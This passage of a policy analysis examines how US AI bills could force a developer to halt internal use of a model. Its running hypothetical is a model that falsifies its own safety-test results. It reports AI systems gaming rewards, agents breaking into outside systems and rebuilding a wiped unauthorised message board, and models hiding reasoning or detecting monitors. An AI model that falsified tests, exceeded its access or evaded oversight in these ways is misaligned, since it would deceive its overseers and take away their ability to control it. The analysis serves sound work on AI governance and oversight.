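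The two sides are closer than the argument suggests, because a provisional order can take effect immediately and still receive early review by a judge. Bank law already provides for both. The FRONTIER Act allows immediate orders but delays judicial review, while Anthropic's draft requires judicial review before an order takes effect.

A judge would also protect the public from only one kind of abuse, because under Anthropic's draft only the Commerce Department could bring a case. If the department held back to avoid offending a favoured company, the model would never come before the judge.

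### What Anthropic has promised to change

Cimino conceded that the wording on state law in Anthropic's draft was "not precise enough". The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation. Hashim says it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act would not do. Under the draft, a suit like California's against OpenAI might therefore be unable to get a model suspended on that ground.

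Cimino promised to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He also thought it was time to reconsider the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which Anthropic had taken from California law. He was vaguer about the power to block models. He agreed that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does, and offered to keep talking.

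He also said the draft would not affect the government's export controls or other national security powers. That seems to conflict with Stanciuc's account that no other agency could suspend a model, and a revised text would need to clarify whether another agency could.

Dario Amodei went further in a post reported on 7 December by 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill and that the text's limits on state law were too broad. He wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. He also said Anthropic would support mandatory testing, evaluators with access like an employee's, and waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI.

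Unlike an emergency order, a waiting period would apply to every developer using a model in this way, so nobody would first have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. But Cimino said in October that Anthropic was still working out whether Amodei's ideas on pacing could become legislation.

### Falsified tests as a trigger

At first, the Kill Switch Act seems the best fit for version B, the private company, because the model has hidden its actions and the tests that decide whether it is allowed to stay in use are arguably a monitoring mechanism.

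But the bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible because developers would stop provoking bad behaviour in tests if every discovery could lead to a shutdown. In version B, however, the exclusion could protect the model because its cheating took place during a test. Officials would have a better argument if the model had altered the results after the test ended.

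The FRONTIER Act's rules on incident reports are better worded. Like California's SB 53, they exclude deception only when it happens in a test designed to produce it. If the Kill Switch Act copied that wording, it would cover a model that cheated on an ordinary safety test.

The Kill Switch Act also defines the companies it covers as those that make "such technology" available to others. The phrase could mean frontier models in general, so that a company selling one model is covered for all of them, or it could mean the particular system, so that a model never made available outside the company is not covered. The Secretary would have to update the definition by rule within 90 days and every year after that, and could probably resolve the ambiguity then.

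The FRONTIER Act clearly covers internal use, but the level of danger it requires is harder to show. The bill lists evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe. The Secretary must also find a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A false test result does not by itself show such a risk.

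The bill gives the Secretary some leeway by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which requires the risk to be near but not the disaster itself. The Secretary could argue that a model with unknown abilities and proven dishonesty already presents such a risk when it works every day on the company's computers. The company would reply that unreliable results show only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

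Whether an order was justified would probably depend on what the tests measured. The Secretary could make a strong case if the model had concealed an ability to break into computer networks, but an order would look like an excuse if the model had exaggerated its accuracy. For cases between these, a provisional order would be very useful. It could ban all use of the model except retesting, and 45 days might well be enough for an outside team to repeat the tests. The results would either support a final order or force the Secretary to lift the provisional one.

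This would be harder under Anthropic's draft. The thresholds are almost the same, but the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge to issue the order before anything stopped, and the judge would not defer to the department. It would need evidence from honest tests, which it might not be able to get without the order. The department would probably lose unless other evidence showed what the model could do. The instruction to weigh harm would matter less than critics fear because an internal model has no customers, though the company could still claim that a halt would set back its research. Even Hashim says the draft has useful provisions on automated AI research, which is the work the model does in version B.

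A FRONTIER order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the outputs or weights of the suspended one. If the falsifying model had produced training data for its successor, the order would probably cover the successor too. It might not if the model had only written code and run experiments, or if the successor was already in training when the order arrived. The Secretary could make sure the successor was covered by naming it in the order, but would need to know about it and explain why it was also dangerous.

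Both bills also limit their coverage by computing power. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later modifications. A developer with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model below that threshold, which the official who administers the bill may raise but not lower. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is $100 million worth of computing at market prices, and the Secretary can raise or lower it.

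### How an overseer could start the process

A cleared overseer could not issue an order under any of the three texts, and could at most refer the problem to an official who can act on it.

The FRONTIER Act would create evaluators suited to this job, called independent verification organisations. They would have access to the largest developers' unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A developer would need an evaluator if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. In version B, the evaluator might discover the falsified tests itself, and the model could be shut down within a week.

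However, the evaluator's duty has the same trigger as the order. If the evaluator thought the falsification was serious but could not say that it threatened a catastrophe, the 72-hour rule would not apply. The evaluator could still include the matter in its regular report.

The Commerce Secretary could also ignore a referral, because the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders does not require an answer to the evaluator. By contrast, the Energy Secretary must publicly accept or reject the nuclear safety board's recommendations. The committees would learn of every emergency order, but that section would not require the Commerce Secretary to tell them about a decision not to issue one. An evaluator whose referral was ignored would be in much the same position as Rockefeller in 2003, knowing about a problem that the executive had decided to tolerate.

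State attorneys general could make this less likely. They may sign up to receive evaluators' reports and referrals, and the bill would let them keep using laws that do not single out AI developers. A state that learned of an ignored referral could not issue an emergency order, but it could ask a court for an injunction under its consumer protection or nuisance law.

The Kill Switch Act provides no evaluators, so officials would depend mainly on the developer, which would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. Officials could also subpoena documents and testimony. An overseer who already knew about the falsified tests could tell them what to ask for, if the overseer's secrecy rules allowed it. In version B, such a tip might be the only way for officials to find out, because the company could decide that cheating on a test was not a reportable incident.

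Anthropic's evaluators would also have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but the period starts only when they finish their assessment, so a slow assessment could delay the warning by weeks. Mowshowitz says the evaluator, whom the developer chooses, would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. He sees this as another reason to take the model down first and argue afterwards.

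### Where the proposals stand

None of these texts had become law by early December 2026. Both House bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them. Democrat Ted Lieu, who wrote the Kill Switch Act with Republican Nathaniel Moran, said in August that it had to pass by the end of the year because AI agents were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)).

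His bill may not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. The text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, and the attack began inside a structured test. A court would probably hold that the agents had left the test once they were loose on the internet, but the drafters could easily make this clear.

The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Another sponsor, Erin Houchin, called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill may lose support because it would stop states from imposing new rules of their own on disclosure, auditing and incident reports. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*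 (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest appeal to Congress was coolly received outside Anthropic.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Reuters report, describes Senate leaders' negotiations over their own bill. The talks involve John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court. In September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government and who should run the safety tests.

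Newsquawk (2026), citing Punchbowl, reported that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill, but that by late October disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. The accounts of their draft mention a power to block only a model's release. If the final bill has the same limit, a company could avoid the order in version B by continuing to keep the model to itself.

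## What an enforceable halt on internal use would require

Each of the bills before Congress contains part of a working halt power, and none contains all of it. An order to stop a company using its own model would probably need to meet ten conditions:

1. The law reaches internal use.
2. Someone other than the developer decides whether the facts fit the trigger.
3. The overseer can test the evidence.
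4. The order names the activities that must stop.
5. The developer has the technical means to stop them.
6. An outsider can confirm that they have stopped.
7. Defying the order costs more than it gains.
8. The order takes effect at once, and a judge reviews it soon afterwards.
9. The order states what would end it.
10. Somebody else can act if the responsible official refuses.

Most of these requirements block ways of evading an order. Prompt review and stated conditions for resuming use mainly protect the company, but they also make the power easier for officials to use and for judges to uphold.

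### Legal reach and an independent trigger

A statute can cover internal use by naming it, as the FRONTIER Act does. Developers can object that running an unsold model on their own computers is research, which governments do not usually license. American law already makes an exception for dangerous germs. A laboratory needs federal registration to hold any germ on an official list, even if the germ never leaves the building. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted work with listed germs at Texas A&M University after the university failed to report that a researcher had caught an infection there. In 2019 it halted such work at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, partly over the treatment of waste water. A similar exception for AI is easier to defend because the break-in at Hugging Face began inside OpenAI's own tests.

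The trigger for a halt is harder to write. Perez found that laws with a threshold for stopping often let the regulated company decide whether the threshold has been met. Among his forty instruments, he counts only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company, one in Korea and one in Vietnam. Even a sincere developer can misjudge whether it needs to stop. Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed, but it paused some training in the summer of 2026 after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

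For version B, the private company, the bank supervisor's trigger for unreliable books remains the best template. Its weakness is that it could halt a model nobody has shown to be dangerous, perhaps over a clerical error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) limits a similar risk with a short deadline. It describes a monitoring system that alerts staff when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. A statute could also require a pause by default but allow more time, such as a day to explain why the reported results differ from the logs, which would usually be enough for an honest mistake.

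### Evidence that an outsider can test

An overseer needs the raw record of each run and the software that scored it to find a falsified test, because a summary may repeat the false result. Even a willing developer can miss incidents in its own records, as Anthropic did. After OpenAI disclosed its break-in, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The scan relied on an AI agent and overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic found them in August only while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

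People can also see evidence without recognising it. According to a United Nations panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

Developers have good reason to worry about giving outsiders this much access, since an evaluator who can read everything can also leak it and may be an easier target for spies than the company. The evaluator could work on the company's premises, read the logs there, and never hold a copy of the model's weights. The logs also need protection from the model, which in version B has already obscured evidence. While each test is running, the logs should be copied to a separate store that neither the model nor its managers can alter. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy, quoted by Perez, that once AI automates research, AI systems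 might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and be very capable of obscuring evidence.

### What companies stopped in 2026

An order to "stop using the model" could mean many things, because a developer can halt specific parts of its work and continue others. OpenAI and Anthropic imposed such halts on themselves in 2026. Several concerned reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts practice tasks and is rewarded for good results.

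| Halt | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | It discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview | Training, from a version saved before the model picked up the bad habits |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the practice tasks and their software, for about a month | Testing and repair of existing tasks |
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Each kind of work, once OpenAI judged it safe |
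| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | Work on Astra that did |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra until they met new rules that required isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. Eleven days later, many of these activities were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company was moving safety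 and alignment work to the new environments first.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and was preparing to release it. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, but development had never stopped completely.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the reasons for its two earlier halts. In February, Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to score well for honesty. By April, Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than it could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in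 use as faulty and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them.

These halts suggest that a developer could obey a precise order within days and resume work in stages. They are weaker evidence of how a company would behave if forced to halt, because each company chose its own trigger, scope and conditions for restarting. Perez notes that Anthropic did not disclose the February or April halts at the time, so outsiders could not have checked them.

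### Naming the activities

In version B, the order should cover research use, training and staff access. Research use includes the code the model writes and the experiments it runs. Training includes work on the model and on any successor that uses its outputs or code. Only staff who need the model for retesting should keep access.

A company given a list like this may do whatever the list leaves out. After a court ordered Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the resulting purchases and showed users a discouraging warning screen before opening the links. The court held Apple in contempt. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a company can be in contempt for violating the spirit of an order that does not mention the company's conduct. A halt order would be safer if it banned all use of the model except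 for listed uses. The three activities would then serve as examples of banned use, and the company would have to ask before adding an exception.

### The technical means to stop

Perez's study of past incidents helps show whether the law or the technology is more likely to fail. He used a May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the other 1,400. He dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For each of the remaining 1,213, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible.

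| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Somebody or something stopped the system | 241 |
| Somebody could have stopped it but did not | 340 |
| A stop was possible, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 |
| A stop was possible, but the technology was missing | 126 |

Institutions made 209 of the 241 stops, through company decisions, official orders, court orders, and cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers. Built-in technical cut-offs made the other 32. In 80 per cent of cases where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was a legal one. For AI agents, however, 30 of the gaps were technical and five were legal.

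The first of these results depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and similar material. His rules treated harm from AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped a system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was possible. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models agreed, he changed five. The database also misses many successful stops because prevented harms go unreported.

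The result for agents matters more for version B but rests on very few relevant cases. Only six of the 30 technical gaps involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Perez also did not preregister this comparison. A car that cannot recognise a lorry needs technology that somebody must invent, whereas a developer can certainly switch off a server.

It is hard to stop everything that matters in a data centre. Perez identifies six places to interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. If the company stops the model from producing new text, an experiment that the model has already launched may keep running. Internal use makes a halt easier in one respect, because a single company controls most of these places and no customers have access.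 If the company rents its computers, the halt order should bind the cloud provider too.

The stopping mechanism must also be out of the model's reach. After OpenAI wiped an unauthorised message board its agents had been using, the agents built another within days of evaluations restarting, according to the panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. Kwon and Casper cite a report by Dario Amodei that AI was writing about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. A developer whose AI writes that much of its code should make sure people have checked the shutdown software and the model cannot edit it.

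A shutdown mechanism creates a security risk, since an intruder who took control of it could paralyse the company. Perez would require the system to authenticate each command and verify that the sender is authorised to give it. A careless shutdown can also do harm. In 2013 firefighters in Quebec shut down the locomotive of a parked oil train after it caught fire, as railway instructions directed. The train's air brakes slowly lost pressure, and it rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. In version B, a hasty shutdown would be more likely to destroy evidence than to kill anyone, so the company should save the weights, the logs and the state of every running job before it cuts the power.

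Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. An annual drill in front of outside observers would be a cheap test and would show how many hours a real halt takes.

### Proof that the work has stopped

In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete algorithms it had built with its users' faces without proper consent. Everalbum's proof of deletion was a sworn written statement. Perez explains that an outsider cannot easily check such a statement because people can copy a model's weights quickly, and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise.

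Nobody can prove that no copy is running anywhere. But serious research with a frontier model uses many processors, which leaves traces in job records, cloud bills and electricity use. Inspectors who compared these before and after a halt order would probably notice large-scale use. They could miss an engineer asking a hidden copy a few questions, but that is much less dangerous than a model training its successor. Staff could also provide evidence if the law protects those who report a breach.

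Researchers have proposed a stronger check, in which processors would need regular authorisation to keep working. Work would then stop by default, as it did when the surveillance court's permissions expired. Perez found no law in force that imposes such controls. Their value would depend on who decided whether to renew the authorisation.

### Whether a fine of $10 million a day is enough

The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty of $10 million a day applies to each violation separately, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. By comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion averaged about $185 million a day.

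| Measure | At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue |
|---|---|
| One day's maximum fine, as a share of daily revenue | 5.4% |
| Time needed to earn one day's fine | 78 minutes |
| Fines over a 45-day provisional order | $450 million |
| Revenue over the same 45 days | $8.3 billion |
| Separate violations needed for fines to exceed revenue | 19 a day |

If a court counted research use, training and staff access as three violations, the fine would rise to 16 per cent of revenue. But revenue is an imperfect measure, because an internal model has no customers, so a company that defied a halt would gain speed rather than preserve sales.

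Suppose the company's revenue is growing by 10 per cent a month, less than half Anthropic's average rate over the year to the third quarter. If obeying a month-long halt put it ten days behind, its revenue would be about 3 per cent lower than otherwise, or roughly $6 million a day. That is less than the daily fine, but a company that defied the order might keep its lead after the breach and the fines had ended. Defying the order for a month would incur $300 million in fines, which the extra revenue would cover in less than two months. The extra profit would take longer to cover them, while a model that sped up research more would shorten the time needed.

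A fine based on a share of revenue would grow with the company, especially if it rose each week. Taking away what the company gained might be even better. The Everalbum order did this by requiring Everalbum to delete the algorithms as well as the data. In version B, the law could forbid the developer to use or sell any successor it trained in defiance of a halt.

The penalty for hiding a problem should be much closer to the penalty for openly defying a halt. A summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) puts the general maximum at $1 million a day, including for developers that fail to report dangers from internal use. That is a tenth of the penalty for open defiance, and concealment may also go undiscovered.

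Criminal liability exposes managers to prison, and the company cannot serve a sentence for them. Besides the ten-year maximum sentence, PolicyRisk's summary lists a criminal fine of up to $1 million, which is trivial at this scale. A chief executive who wanted to defy the order would also need engineers willing to keep the model running, and any who knew about the order would face the same risk of prison. That risk would probably deter defiance more than doubling the civil fine would, but only if the order is clear enough to prove that somebody broke it on purpose and a federal prosecutor is willing to bring the case.

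### Immediate effect and the drilling moratorium

A developer will argue that it should get a hearing before it has to stop, because no court can repair the damage from a mistaken order. But in version B, the model could keep training its successor during the hearing. A temporary order like those bank regulators issue would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court afterward.

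A judge can block a halt that is broader than the evidence supports. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*, a federal judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed.

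An order against one model, based on that model's own test records, would avoid this mistake, but a ban on every company's internal models because one model had cheated might not. Congress could impose such a ban by statute, but an agency using an emergency power would need evidence about each model.

The case also shows how an agency can weaken judicial review by reissuing an order it lost in court. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect. The judge held it in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him because his ruling covered only the original moratorium. An agency could use the same tactic to keep a model switched off. The FRONTIER Act's ban on a second provisional order based on the same evidence would largely prevent this. Judges also need their own technical advice, because without it they may defer to whichever side has the more confident engineers.

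The moratorium's economic harm continued after it ended. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. This is a good reason to decide quickly whether an order should stand.

### Conditions for resuming and the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people. It acted on preliminary evidence, before investigators had established the cause, and it let planes already in the air finish their flights. Even so, it was the last major aviation regulator to act, two days after China's regulator.

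The grounding had no end date. The FAA lifted it in November 2020, after twenty months, once it had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again. Aircraft needed new flight-control software, among other repairs, and pilots needed new training. Airlines had to show that they had removed the danger, but Perez points out that they did not have to wait for the accident investigation to finish.

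A halt on an AI model should follow this pattern. But although Boeing's engineers could identify the faulty software and replace it, an AI developer may not know why its model cheated, and nobody has a test that proves a model honest. If resuming use required proof of safety, a temporary halt could easily become permanent.

The conditions for resuming work should therefore address the defect that triggered the order. In version B, the agency could require the company to pass the original tests under outside supervision, explain how the model altered the results, and block that method. If the company could not find the cause, it could return to a version saved before the cheating began, as Anthropic did in February. The agency should have a deadline for answering each request to resume. It could also let work restart in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra.

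### When the official refuses to act

People who have the power to stop a system often don't use it. In 340 of Perez's incidents, or 35 per cent of those in which the system kept running, somebody could have stopped it and did not. An official may be unsure of the evidence, short of staff, or under orders to leave a favoured company alone.

If the agency does nothing for 72 hours after an evaluator refers a case, the law could require it to give written reasons, with copies to Congress. A second official, such as a state attorney general, could then ask a judge to order the halt. This would give more people a chance to misuse the power, and an ambitious attorney general might take a famous company to court to advance their career. But the second official would have less power than the agency, because a judge would have to agree before anything stopped.

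Some halts take effect without an official ordering them. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. If the law required such a wait, an overseer could examine the tests before internal research use began. The wait would not help if the falsification came to light after the 14 days had passed.

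### Political abuse, rivals and safety research

After the export directive of June 2026 and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, it is reasonable to fear that a government would use a halt power against its critics. A trigger based on test records would leave officials less room for pretexts than one based on national security. Early review by a judge and public reasons for each final order would also help. These measures would not stop an administration from looking harder for faults at companies it disliked. Having outside evaluators examine every large developer on the same terms would reduce that problem but not eliminate it.

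A halt also helps the company's competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier while the world becomes no safer. That seems too pessimistic for a short order against one model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that in November 2026 Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks and that its shares rose on the news. That delay is almost as long as a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last.

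Anthropic's six-week delay was less disruptive than a compulsory halt on internal use would be, because Anthropic could still use its existing models and controlled the timing, whereas a compulsory halt would take away a tool that researchers were relying on. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

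Applying the same rules to every large American developer would make a halt fairer at home, but no American statute can stop a foreign rival from using the time to catch up. Drafters can at best keep orders short and confined to the suspect model, and leave the rest to diplomacy. This objection therefore still has some force, particularly against long halts.

A halt could also interrupt safety work. The suspended model may be finding security flaws or testing other models, and researchers need to study it to learn why it cheated. OpenAI's decision to move safety and alignment work first suggests a sensible exception for such work. But almost any experiment can pass for safety research, so the company should have to name each task and the staff involved, and the overseer should approve each task. Work that also makes the model more capable should normally wait.

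### Version B, day by day

Suppose Congress has passed a law that meets all ten conditions. An outside evaluator works at the company with an employee's access, and the law sets the deadlines below. Some of these deadlines come from existing bills, and others are invented for the example.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator compares the raw logs with the reported scores and sees that the model changed its results. The evaluator secures a copy of the logs and asks management to explain. |
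| 1 | Management has no innocent explanation. The evaluator refers the case to the agency and sends copies to a state attorney general and the responsible committees of Congress. |
| 2 | The agency's engineers confirm the discrepancy, and the agency serves a provisional order. It bans all use of the model except supervised retesting, and all training that uses the model's outputs or code. The company saves its running jobs and logs, shuts the jobs down and removes staff access. |
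| 3 | A named executive swears that the work has stopped. Inspectors check job records, cloud bills and electricity use. |
| 4 | If the agency had done nothing, it would now owe written reasons, and the attorney general could ask a judge for the order. |
| 5 | The company asks a court to lift the order. The model stays off. An outside team starts rerunning the tests on isolated machines, with scoring software that the model cannot reach. |
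| 12 | After a closed hearing, the judge upholds the order but lets the company use the model to finish one urgent security repair, under supervision. |
| 31 | The outside team reports its results. |
| 47 | The provisional order lapses unless the agency has issued a final one. |

If the model passes the honest tests, the agency should still ask how it came to falsify the old ones. Once the company has made sure the model can't falsify tests that way again, low-risk work could resume within days under closer monitoring, followed by training of the successor. The company would have lost the use of its model for about five weeks.

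If the model fails, the agency issues a final order before day 47 and publishes its reasons, leaving out technical details that could help others cheat. The company can retrain the model from an earlier version or abandon it. It must also test any successor that used the model's work before day 2, because the order came too late to prevent that use.

The hardest result to act on would be an unclear one, in which the model passes most of the tests but behaves as though it can detect who is monitoring it. The law should then put the burden of proof on the company, because the company chose to make the model's continued use depend on passing. The agency could allow a few closely monitored tasks under a 90-day order and bar the model from helping to train its successor until better tests are available.
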